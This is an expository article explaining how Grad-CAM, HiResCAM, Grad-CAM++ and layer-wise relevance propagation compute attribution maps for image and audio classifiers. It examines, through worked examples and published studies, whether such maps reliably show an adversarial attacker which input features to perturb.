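# Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on images and audio, and whether they show an attacker what to perturb

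## Classifiers, attribution maps and adversarial examples

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. When a network classifies a photograph as a dog, an attribution method gives every pixel or region a score for how much it mattered to that answer. Together, these scores form an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the picture. Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are widely used attribution methods, and researchers apply them to sound, text and video as well as to images.

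Adversarial examples come from a different line of research. An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong after someone has altered it, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The two subjects are connected by the question of whether an attacker should change the parts of an input that a map marks as most important.

### From pixels to logits, and back

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A greyscale image of $h \times w$ pixels gives $hw$ intensities, and a colour image gives three times as many. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a network as a function of that list, built up from layers. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs sum to 1 and can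 be treated as probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Explanations usually start from the logit, because a class's probability can rise just because the other logits fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into this problem when they generated images typical of a class, and got recognisable pictures by optimising the logit but not by optimising the probability.

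Most layers in a convolutional network slide kernels, which are small grids of learned weights, across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies a kernel's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the input resembles the pattern in the kernel, such as an edge or a patch of fur. *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (Purwins, Li et al., 2019) describes the usual design, in which each layer computes many feature maps, one per kernel, pooling layers in between shrink them, and one or more dense layers at the end combine everything into class scores. Most networks also apply a non-linear function after each layer, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM depends on the fact that each cell in a deep feature map still corresponds to a region of the input, though a large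 one.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list as long as the input itself. Its entry for a pixel is the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay put. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. Close to a given input $x_0$ the network then behaves roughly like a linear function,

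$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + g \cdot (x - x_0),$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$. The approximation can fail quickly as $x$ moves away, since the gradient is a slope at one point.

Simonyan and colleagues made an early attribution map directly from this list by taking the absolute value of each entry and keeping the largest of the three colour channels for each pixel. Such a map shows sensitivity, the effect of a slight change. LRP and DeepLIFT instead report contributions, the share of the output they credit to each feature. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write such scores as numbers that add up to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting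 maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. The conflicts are large. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Sound as a waveform and as a spectrogram

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of thousands of amplitude samples per second. For *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (2018), Becker, Ackermann and colleagues made 30,000 recordings of 60 speakers saying the digits zero to nine. They reduced each recording to 8,000 samples per second and padded it with silence to a length of one second. One of their networks took the 8,000 samples directly as input. Its first layer had kernels three samples long and produced 100 feature maps.

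Their other network took a spectrogram, a grid of energy by time and frequency. The short-time Fourier transform produces this grid by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows, computing the strength of each frequency in each window, and placing the results side by side as columns. Becker and colleagues used windows of 455 samples, about 57 milliseconds, and started a new one every 35 samples. They cropped the result to 227 by 227 values and fed it to a slightly modified AlexNet, a network designed for photographs. It recognised 95.8% of the digits, compared with 92.5% for the waveform network, though they caution that the two had different training settings.

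Purwins and colleagues point out two ways a spectrogram differs from a picture. Its axes measure different things, time and frequency, and a pitched sound puts energy at every multiple of its base frequency, so cells far apart in the grid rise and fall together. A shorter window locates an event more precisely in time but blurs its frequency.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, finds heatmaps more informative on spectrograms than on waveforms. A single waveform sample lasts an eighth of a millisecond at this rate and means nothing to a listener, whereas a spectrogram cell represents a pitch at a moment. An attacker, however, needs a waveform, because that is what a loudspeaker plays. With the settings of Becker and colleagues, every sample lies in 13 overlapping windows, so changing one sample affects 13 columns of the spectrogram. Converting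 an altered spectrogram back to sound requires the phase (where each wave stands in its cycle), which the usual spectrogram discards. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks a speech-to-text system without this conversion, by computing the gradient through both the network and the frequency transform, back to the waveform samples.

### Adversarial examples and their budgets

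NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as test inputs that stay similar to the originals but change the model's prediction. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Some attacks aim to change the attribution map but not the prediction, and Baniecki and Biecek treat these as a separate class.

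Without a limit on the changes, called the perturbation budget, the task would be trivial because the attacker could replace the dog with a cat. The altered input is $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes. Three measures of $\delta$ are common. $L_0$ is the number of features changed. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature, and it doesn't limit how many features change.

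A toy example shows how much depends on the choice. Take an image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier with two classes. Let the first logit minus the second be

$$m = x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4.$$

The classifier chooses the first class when the margin $m$ is positive. At $x = (0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$, $m$ is 0.3, and the attacker has to lower it below zero.

| Budget | Cheapest way to bring the margin to zero | Cost |
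|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | brighten $x_2$ by 0.1 | one pixel |
| $L_2$ | change all four pixels in proportion to their weights | length 0.071 |
| $L_\infty$ | change all four pixels by the same amount, each in its harmful direction | 0.0375 per pixel |

The attacker has to choose which pixel to change only in the first row. An attacker who picked $x_1$, the brightest pixel, would have to darken it by 0.3, three times the change required at $x_2$. Picking $x_4$ would fail because its brightness can fall by only 0.1, which would leave a margin of 0.1.

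None of these metrics measures what people perceive, as Carlini and Wagner conceded in their work on images. They did find that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see, was sometimes enough to fool a large image classifier. For sound, the usual $L_\infty$ unit is one step of a 16-bit sample, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, a change of up to 500 steps is fairly audible but does not drown out the original, and earlier attacks had kept to limits of 400 or 100. Loudness relative to the original is often more informative than a fixed number of steps. Carlini and Wagner measured it in decibels, comparing the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, so that −20 dB means a tenth of the amplitude. Their targeted attacks on speech all succeeded, at −31 dB on average, or roughly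 one thirty-fifth of the recording's amplitude. They fed the sound files straight into the system, without a loudspeaker or microphone in between.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without full access can use a transfer attack, which means making the adversarial example on their own model and then using it against the target. This works often enough that hiding the weights is weak protection. Attackers outside the laboratory may use none of these methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers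 found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

The standard white-box attacks use the gradient and no attribution map. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

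$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

In a linear model with $n$ features and an average weight of size $\bar{w}$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon \bar{w} n$. A colour photograph has over a hundred thousand input numbers, so invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the score, while random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single such step on images of handwritten digits and raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The perturbation was visible, but people could still read the digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images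 and reached very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare exceptions.

### What an attacker would want from a heatmap

FGSM and PGD in these forms may alter every feature, but an attacker who can reach only part of the input has to choose where to act. NIST's examples include stickers on a road sign and attacks that alter only a few frames of a video; another would be a short burst of noise over a longer recording. A heatmap appears to show where to act, and the early literature encouraged that reading. Simonyan and colleagues explained their map as showing which pixels need the smallest change to move the class score the most, which is what such an attacker wants to know. They added that one can expect these pixels to lie on the object. The first claim is about the slope of a function and follows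 from the mathematics, at least for small changes. The second is a guess about where steep slopes occur, and it may not hold for a given network.

Whether maps are reliable enough for this use depends on which of three senses of "reliable" is meant, because in practice a map can be reliable in one sense but not another.

Faithfulness is the extent to which a map marks the features that determine the model's output. Becker and colleagues tested it on their waveform network by setting 1% of the signal to zero and measuring how many digits the network still recognised. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92% when they chose the samples at random and to 77% when they chose those with the highest LRP scores, so the map marked samples that the network uses. But choosing the loudest samples, which requires no explanation method, lowered accuracy to 85%, about half the drop achieved with LRP.

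Consistency is the degree to which a method produces the same map under similar conditions, for example when a network of the same architecture is retrained from a different random initialisation. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always scored the centre of the image highest would be perfectly consistent, yet its maps would contain no information about the network.

An attribution map is useful to an attacker if an attack that follows it succeeds more often, or with a smaller change, than the same attack with the same budget at randomly chosen locations. Without that random-location control, a high success rate may only mean that the model was easy to fool anywhere. A faithful map can still fail this test. Setting a loud audio sample to zero is a drastic change, and the samples whose removal most harms the model's prediction are not necessarily the ones where a faint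 addition harms it most. The map also has to offer something that the gradient does not, because Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT all require access to the model's internals, and an attacker with that access can generally compute the gradient too.

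## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) follows the gradient of a logit back to a layer of feature maps deep in the network and draws its heatmap there, whereas Simonyan and colleagues followed the gradient back to the pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that depend on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel-level methods of the time produced nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

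Grad-CAM builds on class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each of the last feature maps to a single number and pass those numbers through one layer of weights. CAM uses the weight between a feature map and a class as that map's importance to the class. Applying CAM to any other network requires replacing its final layers and retraining it. In the Grad-CAM paper's comparison, this raised the classification error of VGG-16, a standard image network, from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM estimates the weights from gradients, so the network doesn't need to be changed or retrained.

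### The steps

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Choose a class $c$ and backpropagate its logit $S_c$ to that layer. Every cell of every feature map now has its own gradient.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero.
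5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM works for any number that the network computes differentiably from its feature maps, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for the words of an image caption and for answers to questions about a picture.

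Grad-CAM drops the negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes. When the maps were used to locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%. Without those values, an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap shows no evidence against the class. Flipping the sign of the gradients gives a second map, which shows that evidence as regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

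Because the rescaling in step 5 always sets the strongest cell to 1, a class that the network has all but ruled out can get a heatmap as vivid as the top class's. Selvaraju and colleagues show an adversarial image of a boxer dog and a tiger cat that VGG-16 classified as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" had fallen to about $10^{-20}$, but its heatmap still lay on the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It is also a reason to doubt that the heatmap shows an attacker what to perturb, because a change large enough to wipe out the class's probability left the heatmap about where it was.

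### The choice of layer and the loss of resolution

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its cells respond to features such as object parts and still keep positional information, which is lost in the dense layers that follow. The maps became worse at locating the object as they moved to shallower layers, whose cells respond to small local patterns.

Heatmaps computed from a deep layer are coarse. VGG-16 and AlexNet end in feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet, another common design, produces only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the finished heatmap. Each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth gradations inside that square come from interpolation and contain no information about individual pixels. Thin objects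 can disappear from the map. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a network to outline objects, it missed the bicycles in one image, which they attributed to the 14-by-14 grid.

Guided Grad-CAM adds the detail back by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method that passes only positive gradients back through active units. The product for "tiger cat" shows stripes and pointed ears within the region that Grad-CAM marked. But all the fine structure comes from Guided Backpropagation, and *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) points out that in randomization tests, Guided Grad-CAM's results looked convincing even when the network's weights were scrambled.

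### What the human studies tested

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. In the first, 43 workers looked at visualizations of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. Each visualization explained one of the two, and the worker had to pick which, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four methods, with nine answers for each visualization. Workers picked correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone.

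In the second study, 54 workers compared visualizations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the preference for the better network.

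Neither study showed workers the plain heatmap, and both measured what people could read from a picture. To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 images and recorded how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM scores was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still far from 1, the value for identical rankings.

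In their most persuasive example, they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A coarse map was enough here to show whether the network used the face or the clothing.

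### Grad-CAM++ and the size of an object

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that Grad-CAM often marks only part of an object, or only some of several objects of the same class, and attributes this to the averaging in step 3. Suppose three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to three objects, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells, and every active cell has a gradient of 1. The channel weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object nearly disappears from the heatmap even though each of its cells matters as much as any other.

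Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients,

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),$$

where the coefficients $a^k_{ij}$ should compensate for the size of the active area. To compare the methods, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens everything outside the marked region, and fed the result back to VGG-16. On ImageNet the network's confidence fell by 36.8% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.6% with Grad-CAM. A broader heatmap darkens less of the picture, which helps on this test regardless of how the network works. Thirteen people without any background in the field also chose between the two maps for 250 images. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, with 84.23 for "same". The question was which map best described the object, and a map can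 do that well while misrepresenting what the network used.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) found that the coefficients have very little effect. The derivation treats them as constants although they depend on the activations, which Lerma and Lucas liken to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. When they computed the coefficients for VGG-16 on 10,000 images, nearly all were close to one half, apart from a few numerical artifacts with magnitudes above one million. With a constant coefficient of one half, the weights in the three-object example would be 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as Grad-CAM's. Lerma and Lucas attribute Grad-CAM++'s better test scores to the remaining difference, which is that it ignores negative gradients.

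### The averaging error

Grad-CAM++ still ends with one weight per channel, and so it keeps a more serious fault. Take a single feature map of 2 by 2 cells, with activations and gradients

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The channel weight is $(3 + 0 + 0 - 1)/4 = 0.5$. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by it.

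| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| bottom right | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| other two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap marks both active corners equally, though the bottom-right one lowers the class's logit. If a single linear layer turns these cells into the logit, the gradients are that layer's weights, so erasing the top-left activation lowers the logit by 12 and erasing the bottom-right one raises it by 4. An attacker who trusted the heatmap and erased the bottom-right corner would strengthen the class they meant to suppress. The sign-flipped version of Grad-CAM doesn't help either, because its negative weight, −0.5, makes the final ReLU leave the map blank.

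Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example this gives 12 and −4. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful for networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks the logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant, $S_c = b + \sum w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, so the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. The scores $H_{ij}$ therefore add up to exactly $S_c - b$. HiResCAM's scores are then contributions in the sense used earlier, measured against a reference in which every cell is zero.

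CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer of many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. These networks average each feature map before their one fully connected layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in the map and averaging it changes nothing. VGG-16, which was used for most of the results above, ends in three fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for Grad-CAM or HiResCAM on such a network.

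Draelos and Carin compared the methods on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling, where the two methods differ. They showed 42 workers pairs of heatmaps for 250 image-class combinations. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and better focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map larger in 14%, while for potted plants the result reversed. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). Grad-CAM therefore tended to do better on both the workers' judgments and the overlap score, even though its map departs from the network's arithmetic. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never count as evidence of a correct explanation, since a network may recognise a train by its tracks.

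*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that could not have influenced the output. The researchers trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet with the weights from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps fixed at zero. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, and Grad-CAM highlighted areas it could not use. Other researchers have fine-tuned networks to spoil their heatmaps, but this one was not tampered with in that way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a small untrained network with its lower half cut off in the same way and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the picture contains any activity. The cause is again that Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel. HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradient at a cut-off cell is zero.

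The same experiment shows that any map drawn at this depth can only roughly locate the pixels the network used. Cutting off 9 of 14 rows removed 64% of the cells but prevented only 24% of the image from affecting the output, because cells above the cut also respond to pixels below it. HiResCAM's proof is about cells in the last feature map, and a cell can respond to pixels outside the patch where the heatmap draws it.

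Jalwana and colleagues defend averaging the gradients. They argue that a small change in an activation can change gradients sharply, so weighting each cell by its own gradient can exaggerate noise, which averaging reduces. This argument doesn't apply where Draelos and Carin's proof holds, because the gradients there are fixed weights. It may well apply to networks with several layers after the last feature map, or to maps taken at shallower layers. LayerCAM keeps the cell-by-cell product but discards negative gradients, which would give 12 and 0 in the example. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) reports that LayerCAM produces high-resolution maps at shallow layers, where most methods in the family fail.

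### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. A sequence of blocks then updates the tokens, partly through attention, which mixes information from all of them. Many ViTs add a class token that belongs to no patch and use it to make the final prediction.

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, one treats each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 196 patch tokens, and after dropping the class token one can arrange their values in a 14 by 14 grid, like a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) applies this method to the output of the last linear layer in the last block, averages the gradients over the patches to get the channel weights, and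 then follows the usual Grad-CAM steps.

This recipe fails at the output of a standard ViT's last block, because only the class token passes from there to the classifier. Changing a patch token at that point has no effect on the logit, so its gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. A classifier that averages the patch tokens avoids the problem. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe other solutions in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, such as using an earlier block or calculating the weights from the class token's gradient. They list six places within each block to take the values from, including the attention weights. Combining these with the choices of block and weighting rule, they count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard ViT.

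They drew these maps for a correctly classified photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one, but plausibility is a poor guide for the reason Draelos and Carin gave. Attention also weakens the link between a token and its patch, because each token in the later blocks contains information from the whole image.

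Few papers specify which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a ViT. They found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Unless a paper states the block, the type of values and the weighting rule, readers can't reproduce its heatmaps or rule out that the researchers picked the best-looking of a hundred.

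## How layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a prediction over the input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives every pixel or audio sample its own score, whereas Grad-CAM can only shade large squares. LRP starts with the logit of one class and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and continues down to the pixels or audio samples. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, called these shares relevance, and applied LRP to neural networks and to an older kind of image classifier that counts local visual patterns.

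The relevance in every layer has to add up to the same total, a requirement known as conservation:

$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. On photographs of aeroplanes, Bach and colleagues noticed that the tail consistently had negative relevance, while blue sky seemed to help the classification. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, which drops negative totals, could not have shown the tail's effect.

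Conservation alone doesn't determine the scores. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of 3 from one neuron and −1 from another. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, but they give positive credit to the neuron that lowered the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that a conserving map can be meaningless. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so knowing only that a paper used LRP isn't enough to tell how its maps were computed.

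### The basic rule, worked by hand

Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The product $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributes to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias $b_j$, a constant learned in training. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to the contributions:

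$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and no biases. Its two hidden neurons are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2) = 1$, and its output is $h_1 - h_2 = 2$.

1. The output starts with a relevance of 2.
2. Of that output, $h_1$ contributed 3 and $h_2$ contributed −1. Their shares are 3/2 and −1/2, which gives them relevances of 3 and −1.
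3. The input to $h_1$ was 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2.
4. The input to $h_2$ was 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$, a total of 1. Its relevance of −1 therefore becomes −3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.
5. Adding up, $x_1$ gets $1 - 3 = -2$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 2 = 4$. The sum is 2, as conservation requires.

Step 4 illustrates a weakness of the rule. The scores leaving $h_2$ are larger than the relevance that entered it, because the positive and negative contributions to $h_2$ nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, their total would be 0.1, and one unit of relevance would be split into scores of 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues point out that the scores have no upper bound as $z_j$ approaches zero. The other rules are mostly ways to control this growth.

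### Epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio bounded but absorbs some of the relevance. A neuron whose inputs cancel has a small $z_j$ and loses the largest fraction of its relevance, so the rule reduces the scores that would otherwise be most extreme. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, it absorbs nearly all the relevance.

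The gamma rule gives more weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ by $w_{ij} + \gamma \max(0, w_{ij})$ in the numerator and the denominator, so positive weights are multiplied by $1 + \gamma$. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) describe the rule as the best practice against noise in networks with many layers. They saw a pronounced effect in vision transformers, but no visible noise in language models, where they kept the epsilon rule.

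The alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums. Because contributions of opposite sign never meet in one denominator, they can't cancel, and no stabiliser is needed. The user decides how much the negative evidence counts. Bach and colleagues mention $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$ as an example, but in the worked network this would give $h_1$ and $h_2$ a relevance of 1 each, although $h_2$ lowered the output. A common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, which gives them 4 and −2. (Many later papers write the rule with a minus sign and call the same setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$.) The rule also presupposes that each neuron has inputs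 of both signs. All the input to $h_1$ is positive, so with $\alpha = 2$ it would pass on twice what it received unless the software handles this case separately.

The z-plus rule is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. It ignores negative contributions, so a map that starts from a positive logit contains no negative scores. In the worked network, $h_1$ gets all the relevance, which is 2, and $h_2$ gets none. The final scores are 2/3 for $x_1$ and 4/3 for $x_2$.

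| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −0.5 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The rules disagree about whether $x_1$ counts as evidence for or against the class. Under the gamma rule, the score of $x_1$ is negative below $\gamma = 2/3$, positive above it, and approaches the z-plus value as $\gamma$ grows. Testing the network directly doesn't settle the question, because the effect of $x_1$ depends on the size of the change. Setting $x_1$ to zero, as in a removal test, leaves the output at 2, but lowering it from 1 to 0.9 raises the output to 2.2. Someone who trusted the z-plus map and wanted to lower the output would dim $x_1$ and raise it instead. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 4, which agrees with LRP-0.

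In practice, researchers use different rules for different layers. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, use z-plus on convolutional layers and epsilon on dense ones. They describe the resulting maps as sparser, because the combination absorbs weak and contradictory relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, uses epsilon with $\varepsilon = 1$ on the final dense layer and alpha-beta on the convolutional layers. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is a negligible stabiliser only if the numbers in that layer are large. Sparse maps are easier to read, but they are sparse partly because the rules suppress contradictory evidence, whether or not the network relied on it. Some combinations suppress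 so much that the map hardly depends on the later layers.

### When LRP is the gradient times the input

Bach and colleagues stressed that LRP needs no derivatives and works even with activation functions that have none. For many ordinary networks, though, the basic rule, LRP-0, gives the same scores as multiplying each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In the worked network, the gradient is $1 - 3 = -2$ for $x_1$ and $1 + 1 = 2$ for $x_2$. Multiplying each by its input gives −2 and 4, which are the LRP-0 scores.

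Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ amounts to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution, followed by multiplication with the input. The substitution replaces the slope $f'(z)$ of each non-linear function $f$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a ReLU, both equal 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-0 therefore equals gradient times input whenever ReLUs are the only non-linear functions between the input and the logit and no unit multiplies two activations together.

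The equivalence fails for functions that don't pass through zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, equals about 0.5 near $z = 0$, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP with sigmoid and softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and found that it concentrated its scores on a few features and failed to give meaningful maps. Tanh passes through zero, so its ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$ and stays moderate.

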